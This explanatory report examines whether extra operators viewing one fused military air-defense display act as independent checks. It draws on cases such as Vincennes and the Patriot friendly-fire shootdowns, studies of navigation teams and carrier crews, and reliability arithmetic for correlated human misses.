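# Whether additional operators viewing one networked display provide independent checks

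## What a second viewer of a shared display is meant to catch

Warships, air defense batteries and command posts usually put several people in front of one computer-built display of what is flying nearby. Software combines measurements from sensors on many ships and aircraft into a single set of tracks, called the shared picture, which everyone on the network sees. A track is the system's record of one detected object, including its position, movement and identity label.

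Commanders tend to count the people watching a display as a safeguard. Giving two or more people the same monitoring task, in the hope that one will notice what another misses, is called human redundancy. It is a reasonable safeguard against some mistakes but a weak one against others, and much depends on where the mistake originated.

### How returns, replies and reports become one track

A radar sends out pulses and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance, direction and height. Some radars also measure its speed toward or away from the antenna. These measurements don't establish whose aircraft it is, so crews use identification friend or foe (IFF), which queries an aircraft's transponder and treats a valid reply as evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much weaker evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because transponders break.

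Other units' reports arrive over Link 16, a military data link that ships and aircraft use to exchange tracks and their own positions. Integrated Publishing's *Link-16 Data Exchange* lists surveillance tracks and participants' own location reports as separate groups of messages. A friendly fighter can therefore appear twice, as a track from another unit's radar and as the position it transmits.

Link 16 mostly carries finished tracks. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by staff of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a US Navy system that works on raw measurements instead. Each ship's processor receives every other unit's unfiltered radar measurements, converts them to its own coordinates and combines them statistically, giving more weight to the more accurate sensors. The calculation also includes IFF replies. If one ship's radar loses the object for a while,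 the track continues on the others' data. The system assigns identity using rules about speed, position relative to borders and airways, and IFF replies. An operator can enter those rules at one designated console, and every unit on the network then applies them identically.

The system is old but still in service. Kunstmann (2025), in *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, lists versions on aircraft carriers, some cruisers and destroyers, and E-2 radar aircraft, and with Marine units ashore. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *CEC* (2021), the processors all run the same algorithms, "resulting in each unit having the same display of air tracks."

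The system is designed to show every ship the same picture, because ships that disagree about what is in the air cannot easily divide targets among themselves. This makes it harder to get a second opinion. Combining measurements from several radars improves a track's position because their errors partly cancel, but errors in a track's label do not cancel this way. If a friendly aircraft's IFF reply never enters the calculation, every ship will apply the same rules to the same data and display the same wrong label.

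Newer systems that use artificial intelligence extend the arrangement to far more people. The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main AI-supported platform for intelligence and targeting, not an air defense tracker. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, written by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite and drone footage, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. Unpublished documents from Palantir, the contractor, describe interfaces that "share a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace."

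Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS extrapolated its figure of 80,000 for the following spring from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, so that figure deserves some caution. But Maven's use has clearly spread. By September 2026 every US combatant command was using it, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, as reported in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

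Mande and Allen write that analysts used to compare the outputs of disconnected systems, sometimes carrying printouts between terminals, and that this took a lot of time. It surely did, but it also gave analysts a chance to notice when the outputs differed. Maven's users still review the labels that the models produce, and the value of that review depends on what else they look at when they do it.

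### Who watches, and why the Navy expects them to object

A warship's watch team follows tracks and directs weapons from the combat information center (CIC). In *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, Calfee and Rowe (2004) interviewed five experienced air defense specialists, then built a computer model of an eleven-person team on a cruiser with Aegis, the Navy's automated system for tracking targets and controlling weapons.

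Four of the watchstanders mainly supply the information shown on the display. The radar systems controller runs the ship's main radar. The identification supervisor sends IFF challenges and, when told to, starts the procedure for querying or warning an aircraft. The electronic warfare control officer looks for radar emissions that might reveal an aircraft's type, and the tactical information coordinator operates the data links. Another watchstander, known as Red Crown, monitors friendly aircraft for the whole group of ships.

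The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator manages identification for the one ship, and its tactical action officer leads the watch team. Two force-level officers do similar work for the whole group, and one of them, the force tactical action officer, makes the major decisions on how to classify a contact and whether to release weapons. The missile systems supervisor fires on orders, and the combat systems coordinator keeps the equipment running. All of them work with contacts labeled friendly, neutral, unknown, suspect or hostile.

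Crews have no doubt changed since 2004, but hardly any two of the eleven members listed have the same job, which a headcount would not show. The team is mainly a division of labor, and its members serve as checks only to the extent that they look at one another's work and object when something is off.

The Navy expects watchstanders to challenge and correct one another's errors, a duty it calls forceful backup. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of forceful backup among the causes of the cruiser USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a friendly fighter in December 2024.

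It is harder to say how much a crew can check under attack. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). He wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, so commanders have to rely on their teams. In the next paragraph, he wanted a senior watchstander to confirm or reject important reports, particularly those that change the situation just before the captain fires. The two positions are compatible if the crew checks a few things and trusts the rest, but someone has to choose which things to check.

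The rest of this report uses an invented example. A friendly fighter is flying back to its carrier at night, and the shared picture labels its track as a hostile missile. Five operators on the network have that track on their screens: the identification supervisor, the Red Crown watchstander, the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical action officer and the missile systems supervisor. If none of them objects, the question is whether the label has passed five checks, one, or none.

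### A wrong picture, a wrong reading and a wrong action

In the five-operator case the picture itself is wrong, so even operators who read it perfectly will see a hostile missile. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes a known fault of this sort in the US Army's Patriot air defense missile system, in which batteries operating close together cause false targets to appear on an operator's screen. In the system's automatic mode, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks of each other in 2003, and the paper reports that problems in the automatic mode were believed to be responsible. A second soldier at the same screen would have seen the same false targets and had the same 15 seconds to question them.

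A person can also misread a correct picture. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas. Crowe reported that the ship's sensors had collected accurate data. Yet in the last half-minute or so before the order to fire, the tactical information coordinator was reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude. It was still climbing, and was above 13,000 feet by the time the missiles left. Crowe called this the most puzzling mistake, though he doubted that it determined the captain's decision. Three other watchstanders supported the report, "although it is not clear that they had arrived at that conclusion independently."

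In *The Fog of War*, a later official history, Cox (2018) writes that the computer had moved the airliner to a new track number and given its old one to a US Navy jet that was descending toward a carrier far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. On this account, the software contributed to the misreading. Even so, the airliner was climbing, and its real track was on the cruiser's own system the whole time.

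Finally, someone may read the picture correctly and then do the wrong thing. Suppose the label in the five-operator case is right, and a real missile is approaching near the friendly fighter. The tactical action officer can tell them apart and orders the missile engaged. The missile systems supervisor, in a hurry, selects the neighboring track, which is the fighter's.

A second viewer has a fair chance of catching the misreading and the wrong selection, because in both cases the display shows the correct information. Anyone who looked up the airliner's current track could have seen that it was climbing, not descending. Similarly, a viewer watching the missile systems supervisor's selection could see its friendly label. The chance is only fair because the viewer needs time and a readable display. Crowe recommended that Aegis be able to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen,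 and he thought the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

When the display itself is wrong, comparing a colleague's words with the screen reveals no conflict, because the colleague has read the screen correctly. Reading it more carefully only strengthens their agreement. To catch this error, one of the five has to use information besides the label. Someone might know that a fighter is due back at about this time, notice that the object is flying too slowly for a missile, or hear a pilot on the radio from roughly that position. People do notice such things, so extra viewers can help. But a crew that has none of this information, or doesn't use it, gains little from another viewer.

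One operator's misreading can give everyone else on the network a wrong picture. The F-14 label on Flight 655 began with an operator aboard Vincennes, who attached a military IFF reply, most likely from a fighter on the ground, to the airliner that had just taken off. The frigate USS Sides, another American warship nearby, then received the label as information rather than as one operator's reading of the evidence.

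### What independence means, and how a crew loses it

A second operator is an independent check if their chance of missing an error is the same whether or not the first operator missed it. Independence differs from accuracy. An operator who overlooks half of all wrong labels is still independent if his misses are unrelated to his colleague's, while one who overlooks very few is not independent if her colleague overlooks exactly the same ones. Dependence is the degree to which one person's miss makes another person more likely to miss the same error, and separate chairs, consoles and ranks do not remove it.

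One of the three ways crews lose independence is by sharing the same information, as the five operators do if they have only the label. A wrong label in the shared picture is then a common-cause error, one that reaches every operator at once from a single source.

Having other information available does not fully solve this problem because of automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It can lead people to miss an event that the automation did not announce (an omission error) or to follow a wrong instruction even though other available information contradicts it (a commission error). If Red Crown has a list of returning aircraft but goes by the label anyway, the list provides no check on the label.

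Operators may also work less hard on a shared task than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In a related effect, diffusion of responsibility, each person feels less obliged to act because someone else could. The anti-air warfare coordinator might not recheck the track, assuming that the identification supervisor already has, while the identification supervisor assumes that a senior officer will.

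A second viewer may never doubt what the display shows, or may have doubts and not voice them. Crowe noted that one officer aboard Vincennes suggested that the contact could be a commercial aircraft, and that nobody else in the CIC disputed the F-14 label.

According to Cox, the captain of Sides, Commander David Carlson, knew of the F-14 designation but checked it. He had radio warnings sent, then had his missile radar pointed at the aircraft to see whether it would react as a fighter probably would. It did not react, it gave off none of the emissions of an F-14, and his own radar showed it climbing gradually. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had a better picture than he did, so he did not pass his conclusion on.

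## Tracing where each operator's information comes from

Commander Carlson could doubt the F-14 label on Flight 655 because he checked his frigate's own radar. Anyone judging a crew can start by asking what each operator would still know about an object if its label were removed from the screen.

### Sources that bypass the shared picture

An assessor lists everything an operator could use to judge a track, then traces each item to its origin, which might be a radar echo, a pilot's spoken report, a printed schedule or a visual sighting. The assessor then removes items that reach the operator through the shared picture and items the operator has no time to consult. Cummings and colleagues considered the Patriot crews' 15 seconds too short to establish by any other means of communication whether a target was friendly.

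Unprocessed returns from a ship's radar usually stay on the list, since they carry no label and can expose a wrong one, for example by showing that a supposed missile is flying at the speed of an aircraft coming in to land. But the same radar also feeds the shared picture, so its returns are much less useful for detecting a fault in the radar itself.

Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave operators the detailed data, and the other summarized the data graphically while a search algorithm narrowed the options. In preliminary results, military users found the detailed display too much work but thought the summary left out information they needed to understand the problem fully. A finished label on a track also saves operators work but leaves out detail they may need.

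On voice circuits, a pilot who radios his own position is an excellent source, but an operator on another ship who confirms that a track is hostile may only be reading out the label that everyone already has. The listener won't know unless he asks what the other operator is looking at.

What a lookout sees does not depend on the software, though at night he may see only a fighter's lights, and only when it is fairly close. If someone has already told him to search for an incoming missile, his expectation comes from the shared picture even if what he sees does not. The flight schedule is safer in this respect because it predates the label, but flights run early and late.

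Knowledge of equipment faults is easy to leave off the list. A Patriot soldier who has heard about the system's false targets has a reason for doubt that did not come from the screen. He still won't know what is really out there, but he will know to look further. This knowledge depends on training. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US Army admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training and that operators commonly lost awareness of air tracks. In a document that Cummings and colleagues quote, the Army described its soldiers as "100% reliant on Patriot weapon system," which would leave them no source outside the system to list.

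The table lists information sources for the five operators who see a returning fighter labeled as a missile. These sources are invented, but they fit the jobs that Calfee and Rowe's specialists described.

| Operator | Sources outside the shared picture | Could they contradict the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Identification supervisor | A new IFF challenge to the aircraft | Yes, if a valid reply comes back; silence settles little |
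| Red Crown | Flight schedule; radio contact with returning pilots | Yes, from either source |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator | Returns from the ship's own radar; voice circuit to other ships | Yes, from speed and height; from another ship only if its crew checked its own sensors |
| Tactical action officer | Lookout's reports; knowledge of recent equipment faults | Yes, if the lookout sees aircraft lights; a known fault only gives a reason to look further |
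| Missile systems supervisor | None | No |

Four of the five operators could contradict the label, but their four checks are not all independent. An electrical failure aboard the fighter could disable both its transponder and its radio, and the identification supervisor and Red Crown would then lose their best evidence. If the tactical action officer knew the flight schedule only because Red Crown had read it to him, a mistake in the schedule would mislead them both. It therefore makes sense to count the separate sources of information before counting the operators who have it.

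The table also gives only an upper limit, because a person may have a source and not use it, or use it and keep quiet. Aboard the submarine USS Greeneville, the sonar operator and a control technician did not question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it, according to an article in a patient-safety foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003).

It is mostly a good thing that the five have different information. Saner et al. (2009) point out that team members often do not all need to be aware of the same information. Red Crown has a schedule the others have not read, which helps in catching a wrong label. Sending everyone the same tracks over the network does no harm as long as people keep consulting the sources they had before.

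### How a navigation team exposes a bad bearing

A list of sources shows who could notice an error, but research on distributed cognition gives a better idea of when people actually do. This field studies how a group and its instruments together remember, compute and decide, and much of its research goes back to Edwin Hutchins's fieldwork on the bridges of US Navy ships. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) traces the work to November 1980, when Hutchins boarded a ship bound for Seattle to study the operators of its steam plant but spent most of a day watching its navigation.

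One person usually navigates a ship at sea, but a team takes over when it enters or leaves port. About every three minutes, two crew members, one on each side of the ship, sight landmarks through a telescopic device that shows their compass bearings. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter then draws each bearing on the chart as a line through its landmark, and the ship should lie where the lines cross.

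Two lines are enough to give a position, but they still cross at a point when one of the bearings is wrong, so the team takes a third. Three lines seldom meet at exactly one point, so they enclose a small triangle, and a bad bearing makes the triangle larger. If a bearing is wrong by an angle *e* and its landmark is at a distance *d*, the line misses the ship's true position by *d* × sin *e*. If the other two lines are accurate, they cross at the true position, and a three-degree error in the bearing to a landmark two nautical miles away puts the third line about 210 yards from that crossing.

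The triangle shows whether the bearings agree, so an error that affects all three can sometimes go undetected. If the compass is off by the same angle for every bearing, the lines will usually still fail to meet at one point. But if the ship and the three landmarks lie on one circle, the lines cross at a single point in the wrong place, and the fix looks perfect to the plotter.

Seifert and Hutchins (1989), in *Learning from Error*, report that the teams they observed made surprisingly many errors but corrected virtually all of them before they affected the final result, so the finished positions gave little sign of how many there had been. The researchers took notes on several ships and made recordings on some of them. Those records would not include an error that neither the researchers nor the team noticed, so "virtually all" applies only to errors that were noticed.

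According to Seifert and Hutchins, to notice a teammate's error, a person must have access to the faulty work or some sign of it, know enough to expect something different, and be attentive. Attention is harder to maintain under a heavy workload, when people make more errors and have less time to watch one another.

The teams had unusually good conditions for catching each other's errors. New navigators start by taking bearings and move on to plotting them, so plotters know from experience how taking bearings goes wrong. Seifert and Hutchins doubt that anyone planned it that way. They also describe a novice who had to work out at noon how far west the ship could go and still be back in harbor at 1600. He marked a spot four hours' travel from the harbor entrance, which left no time for the ship to get there first. A more experienced quartermaster who was watching him pointed out the mistake.

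Having two people look at the same number does not provide an independent check if they treat it the same way. Bearing takers often passed on errors they could have caught, because they treated a bearing as three digits on a scale. The plotter had to turn those digits back into a direction, which made errors easier to see. Seifert and Hutchins suggest giving bearing takers a full 360-degree compass display instead of a partial one, to remind them that the digits represent a direction. Likewise, a missile systems supervisor needs a track's label to know what to fire at, while Red Crown can ask whether one of the carrier's own aircraft should be there.

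Some ships go further and appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations but watches how the others do them and whether the result fits the world outside the ship. Taking a skilled person off the calculations may leave more errors to catch. In a forum thread, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner who saw this kind of navigation on Navy ships between 1972 and 1987 recalls another safeguard. While the bridge team took its bearings, a second team in the CIC plotted the ship's position by radar for comparison. This is only one person's recollection, but it describes a check that used a separate source of information.

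Suppose ten people see only the finished position on the chart, without the three lines. They cannot detect the bad bearing, because the evidence for it was the large triangle those lines formed. They would need other evidence, such as a depth reading that doesn't match the chart. Navigation teams do take a depth reading with each fix.

An air defense label is more like the finished position than the three lines. If one sensor's data suggested a fighter and another's suggested a missile, software chose between them before the label appeared, and five people looking at the label cannot tell whether the choice was close. The same concern arises on commercial ships. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge* uses the grounding of the Royal Majesty to argue that automation delays both the opportunities to detect an error and the error's consequences.

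### Showing teammates the evidence behind a label

If the problem is hidden evidence, one remedy is to show it to more people. Bolstad and Endsley (1998), in *Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays*, tested this with 16 pairs of paid participants in a simplified air defense game. In each pair, an intelligence officer identified aircraft from the readings of three sensors, and an air commander, who normally saw only the resulting label, decided which aircraft to shoot down.

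The experimenters told the participants that sensor A was right 75% of the time and that sensors B and C were each right 50% of the time. The three sensors agreed for a third of the aircraft, had missing readings for another third, and conflicted for the rest. Each pair played five ten-minute rounds with a barrier between their monitors and five without it. Without the barrier, the commander could see the sensor readings behind each label, and the intelligence officer could see the commander's radar screen.

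Pairs that started with the barrier did worst, with about 244 penalty points a round. The points mostly measured which aircraft got through to the base. Pairs that started without the barrier did better and kept their advantage after it went up. But while the screens were visible, the intelligence officers identified aircraft more slowly. Bolstad and Endsley concluded that the participants had spent time learning each other's jobs, which helped them later. In half the pairs, the partners had also read each other's instructions and discussed a joint strategy before playing. These pairs averaged about 150 penalty points, compared with 218 for the others.

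This result shows that a shared display can improve a team's coordination, but not that commanders used the sensor readings to catch wrong labels. The analysis of identification accuracy compared patterns of sensor data and did not separate the rounds with visible screens from those without.

The intelligence officers' handling of conflicting readings is more worrying for anyone relying on a fused display. When sensor A disagreed with sensors B and C, they identified fewer than 60% of the aircraft correctly, mainly because most officers went with A. When A's reading was missing, they accepted what B and C showed and did about as well as with complete data. They did not spend longer looking at the incomplete data, and they seem to have assumed that A would have agreed. If software drops a conflicting reading before anyone sees it, operators may well treat the remaining ones as unanimous.

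In a second experiment, described in *The Effects of Task Load and Shared Displays on Team Situation Awareness*, Bolstad and Endsley (1999) compared ways of sharing information. In six pairs, each person saw only their own screen. Another six pairs could also see the teammate's whole screen, and six had a condensed display of only the items that the teammate's work made relevant. The commander's condensed display showed the sensor readings for each aircraft in a corner of the radar screen. Every pair played with up to three, six and nine aircraft on the display at once.

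Pairs who could see both screens in full earned fewer points and collected more penalties than pairs who could each see only their own. This gap appeared when there were more aircraft to handle. Pairs with the condensed display earned about as many points as those without sharing and had slightly fewer penalties, though the difference in penalties was too small to rule out chance. With at most three aircraft, the kind of display made no measurable difference.

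Commanders took longest to attack when they had the condensed display, probably because they were considering the sensor readings. Bolstad and Endsley suspect that those with the whole screen were often too overloaded to use it, which seems plausible. But the evidence for the ranking is weaker than it looks, because the statistical tests treat 162 six-minute rounds as separate observations, although they came from only 18 pairs, each using only one kind of display.

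For the five-operator case, the experiment suggests sending the tactical action officer the few measurements that the missile label is based on. Another screen full of tracks would probably be worse than nothing in a busy engagement. The measurements would let him catch a bad inference from good data, but not a sensor error, because he and the identification supervisor would have the same bad readings.

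Sharing a display also changes how people talk. In the 1999 experiment, commanders volunteered less information aloud when the intelligence officers could get it from a screen. Banks and McKeran had pairs run a simulated process plant and found that shared displays helped them maintain performance when faults arose, because they had less need to question each other. This helps in an emergency, but questions also reveal when two people believe different things, so a crew that no longer needs to ask may lose a check without noticing.

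### Overlapping crews on aircraft carriers

The case for having many people watch the same work rests largely on studies of aircraft carriers. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) spent time aboard several and asked how young crews with constant turnover could run such dangerous operations so well. Part of their answer was overlap. Nearly everyone helping to land an aircraft listened to several voice circuits at once, and experienced listeners reacted almost immediately to anything that did not fit the routine. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop flight operations without asking permission, and the Navy would not punish him for being wrong.

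Their best example is the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft. Someone had to identify each aircraft so that crews could set four separate engines for its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship might be listening as the crews did this, and people in two other places repeated the settings. By April 1987, USS Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft.

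That record is impressive, but one ship could have avoided serious errors by luck. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had had six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years, which Rochlin and colleagues convert to roughly one per million settings. At that rate, a ship would have about a 37% chance of making no serious errors in a million settings. The fleet-wide rate is better evidence, even though it relies on people's memories, and it is very low for work that people do by hand in a hurry.

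Whether the overlapping people had separate information depends on the error. If one engine crew hears the right weight but sets the wrong one, anyone who heard the original order can notice when the crew reports its setting, so the listeners are a good check. But if the control tower announces the wrong type of aircraft, all four crews will set their engines as ordered, and a listener who has only the voice circuit will hear four consistent reports. To catch this error, somebody has to look at the aircraft or know which one is due.

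Some people on aircraft carriers could observe the operation directly. The landing signal officer, who guides the pilots in, has to judge the approach by eye. Rochlin and colleagues also recognized the risk of a collective error. They note that the four engines are in different compartments with separate crews, so such an error can arise only at the command level, in the tower, and they report that the tower had other independent cross-checks. Their account supports overlap among people who could see different parts of the operation, but gives much weaker support for adding people who hear the same announcement.

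The carrier's Combat Direction Center, the room from which officers direct the ship in combat, is closer to the five-operator case. Rochlin and colleagues found several people there who were "just watching," either keeping track of one another's jobs or following the situation from other locations. Every task had a backup elsewhere on the carrier or in its group of ships. At the time, operators read the radar and logged what they saw with grease pencils. A colleague watching them could see both the radar reading and the entry, and could notice if they did not match. Someone watching a fused track today sees only the entry unless they call up the data behind it.

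The carrier findings also generalize only to a limited extent. *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that the original studies covered parts of larger organizations, such as flight operations, which may not represent the whole. Flight crews also repeat the same landing routine thousands of times, so a listener knows what normal sounds like, whereas a ship's crew gets far less practice with missile attacks.

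Bakx (2010), in *Social Redundancy in Cross-Collaboration*, studied a much smaller team, the two pilots of an Apache attack helicopter. She interviewed six pilots and five senior staff in a European unit, watched training and reviewed mission recordings. The pilots covered for each other extensively, but she warned against trusting this blindly. They had similar training, usually served in the same unit and sat in the same aircraft. These similarities help two people anticipate each other but make it harder for either to bring a fresh view.

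Bakx draws on Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which argues that duplicate parts of a system are often less independent than their designers believe. Sagan also observed that backups hide failures by making up for them. This happened with the arresting gear, because the Navy did not document setting errors that someone corrected in time. We therefore cannot tell from the record how many of Enterprise's million settings were wrong at first, or whether the people who caught the mistakes had heard something on the circuit or seen the aircraft.

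## Calculating what an extra operator adds when people miss the same errors

How many wrong labels a crew will catch depends on how often each person misses an error and how often two people miss the same one. A commander cannot work this out only from knowing which operators could contradict a wrong label. The arithmetic is fairly simple, and much of it comes from engineers who had to estimate the reliability of nuclear plants and software.

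### Unrelated misses and hidden errors

Let *m* be the chance that one person misses a wrong label. If *n* people each have this chance and their misses are unrelated, the chance that all of them miss is *m* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(all miss) = *m*ⁿ

With *m* = 0.3, two people both miss 9% of wrong labels, and five people all miss about 0.24%, or one in 400. If people differ in skill, the share they all miss is the product of their individual miss rates.

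Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, do this calculation for one worker checking another. If both have the same error rate and there is no dependence between them, the chance that the first makes an error and the second misses it is the square of that rate. Swain and Guttmann call such a situation "most unusual."

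A shared display is an obvious reason why. Suppose that a share *c* of wrong labels cannot be detected from the display at all. Everyone who relies on the display misses those, and the independence formula applies only to the rest:

P(all miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ

The table compares the two formulas when the display hides 30% of all errors and each person misses 30% of the rest.

| Viewers | All miss, nothing hidden | All miss, 30% of errors hidden |
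|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 51% |
| 2 | 9% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 31.9% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 30.2% |

A second viewer is still worth adding because the crew then misses about 15 fewer errors in every 100. A third catches about four more, and a fourth and fifth together catch fewer than two more. The crew will still miss at least 30% of errors, however many viewers it has.

One person with another source can help catch many more errors. Suppose that Red Crown's flight schedule could expose every hidden error, and that the person checking it also misses 30% of the errors he could catch. The five then miss 9.2% of wrong labels instead of 30.2%. No real schedule would expose every hidden error, but even one that exposed half of them would reduce the figure to about 20%.

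A commander can use the same numbers to judge how much reassurance to take from a crew's silence. This example assumes that one hostile label in 100 is wrong and, for now, ignores the false objections that larger crews also raise. If five operators with unrelated misses all stay silent, the chance that the label is wrong falls to about one in 40,000. If the display hides 30% of errors, the chance falls only to about one in 330. One silent operator using that display would lower it to about one in 195, so the other four add rather little.

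### Why two strangers miss the same errors

Real errors range from easy to hard to notice. A wrong label may be obvious on an empty screen and very hard to notice among 40 tracks. This variation is enough to make people miss the same errors, even if they never communicate.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and take a majority vote, hoping that different versions will fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee defined an input's difficulty as the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on it, then imagined choosing programmers at random from that population.

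The proof carries over directly to operators. Let *d* be the difficulty of a particular error, meaning the chance that a randomly chosen operator misses it. Two operators chosen separately both miss that error with probability *d*². Over many errors, they both miss at a rate equal to the average of *d*². The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how much it varies. Since the average difficulty is just the overall miss rate *m*,

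P(both miss) = *m*² + variance of *d*

The first term is the independence prediction, and the second is the excess over that prediction. The excess is zero only if all the errors that come up are equally hard to catch.

For example, suppose that half of all errors are easy to catch and half are hard, and that each operator misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each operator misses 50% overall, so if misses were independent, two operators would both miss 25%. But they both miss 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones, or 41% overall. Five operators all miss about 30%, compared with 3% if misses were independent.

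In this example, neither operator influences the other, and their chances of missing any one error are independent. Their misses are still dependent across all errors, because an error that the first operator misses is probably a hard one. Nine out of ten errors that the first operator misses are hard, so the second operator also misses 82% of the errors the first one missed.

The hidden errors in the previous formula are the extreme case, with a difficulty of 1. A large crew is more likely to catch difficult errors that are not hidden, because each extra person has some chance of noticing them. With 20 viewers, the crew in the example would miss only about 6% as a group, but nobody is going to assign 20 people to one track.

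If three operators with these miss rates voted on each label and the majority decided, they would miss half of the wrong labels, the same share as one person alone. Adding voters makes the crew better at catching easy errors and worse at catching hard ones, and in this example the two effects cancel. If any one of the three can stop the engagement by objecting, they fail to stop it for 36.5% of the wrong labels. Whether extra operators help therefore depends partly on whether one objection is enough to stop the engagement.

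Eckhardt and Lee had hardly any data on how difficulty varied in real software, so they explored assumed distributions. The size of the excess still has to be measured. Their model also draws everyone from a single population, whereas a warship's watch team includes people with different jobs. Because of those differences, operators can miss fewer errors together than they would if their misses were independent. Suppose that Red Crown, with his flight schedule, misses only 10% of the errors that are hard for the identification supervisor and 90% of those that are easy for her. Each still misses half of all errors, but together they miss only 9%, compared with 25% if their misses were independent.

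Training may have the opposite effect. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's approach to programs that improve through debugging, and examines whether the versions become less diverse as they become more reliable. A crew that practices on a standard set of exercises might have the same problem. If practice eliminates all misses on the easy errors in the first example but doesn't help with the hard ones, each operator's miss rate drops from 50% to 45%, while the rate at which two operators both miss drops only from 41% to 40.5%. The squadron's individual test scores would improve, but the second viewer would catch fewer of the first one's misses.

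### The nuclear industry's five levels of dependence

Assessors often have no record of which operators missed which errors. For such cases, Swain and Guttmann's handbook offers the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in which the assessor judges how dependent two actions are by picking one of five levels. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second person fails when the first has failed.

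The table applies these formulas to two people who each miss 10% of errors when judged alone.

| Level of dependence | Chance that the second person misses too | At *m* = 0.1 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *m* | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19*m*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*m*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.29% |
| High | (1 + *m*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

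P(second misses, given that the first missed) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*m*

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, which the five levels set at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. High dependence (*a* = 1/2) can be pictured as the second person repeating the first person's miss half the time and otherwise judging independently.

The choice of dependence level greatly affects the result, since moving from zero to high dependence makes a joint miss more than five times as likely. Swain and Guttmann advise the assessor to assume more dependence when two actions are close together in time and space, belong to the same function, or involve people of similar training, status and responsibility. They also advise taking the higher level when in doubt between two, and rechecking the chosen level if the calculated chance of a joint failure is very small when one person is checking another.

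In their income tax example, two people can be independent for one kind of error and completely dependent for another. A customer gives a tax firm a false but believable record of his expenses. The firm cannot detect the false record, so the two are completely dependent for that error. If he also prepares his own return separately, his arithmetic mistakes and the firm's are independent.

The example continues with a man checking his own sums. The dependence between his two calculations is rated high if he adds the column again in the same direction, and low if he adds from the bottom up. Even then, he may again read a badly written 3 as an 8. If he waits a day, the second calculation is practically independent, but he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction on the form the same way again.

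Using a single level of dependence for the whole crew would therefore be a mistake when five operators see a returning fighter labeled as a missile. The missile systems supervisor depends completely on the label because the display is the supervisor's only source. But if the tactical action officer misreads a track's height, the supervisor might well read it correctly, so low or moderate dependence would be reasonable.

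Swain and Guttmann were willing to set the formulas aside when they could reason about a case directly. In one example, a technician sets up his test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments, so all three seem to need adjusting. If the setup error is small, they judged that he would adjust the first without suspicion but become suspicious at the second nine times in ten. If the error is large, the adjustments are bigger than he is used to, and they put the chance that he changes all three without suspicion at one in 1,000. These are informed guesses, not measurements, but the reasoning seems sound. Similarly, a crew has a pattern to notice when a fault suddenly labels six friendly aircraft as hostile, but not when it mislabels a single fighter.

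THERP becomes less reliable with more than two people. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that each person's chance of failure depends only on whether the person immediately before them failed, which Swain and Guttmann admit is not entirely valid. In the crew whose display hides 30% of errors, a single viewer misses 51%, and someone who follows a viewer who missed also misses 71% of the time. Under THERP's assumption, the chance that five people all miss an error is 0.51 × 0.71⁴, or about 13%. The true figure is 30%, because all five miss the errors that the display hides.

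The five levels of dependence also have a weak empirical basis. Swain and Guttmann were mainly concerned with successive tasks by one person, and Yang and Park report that the levels had no documented technical basis. Swain and Guttmann's handbook recommended revising the levels as data came in, but analysts still use them unchanged more than 40 years later.

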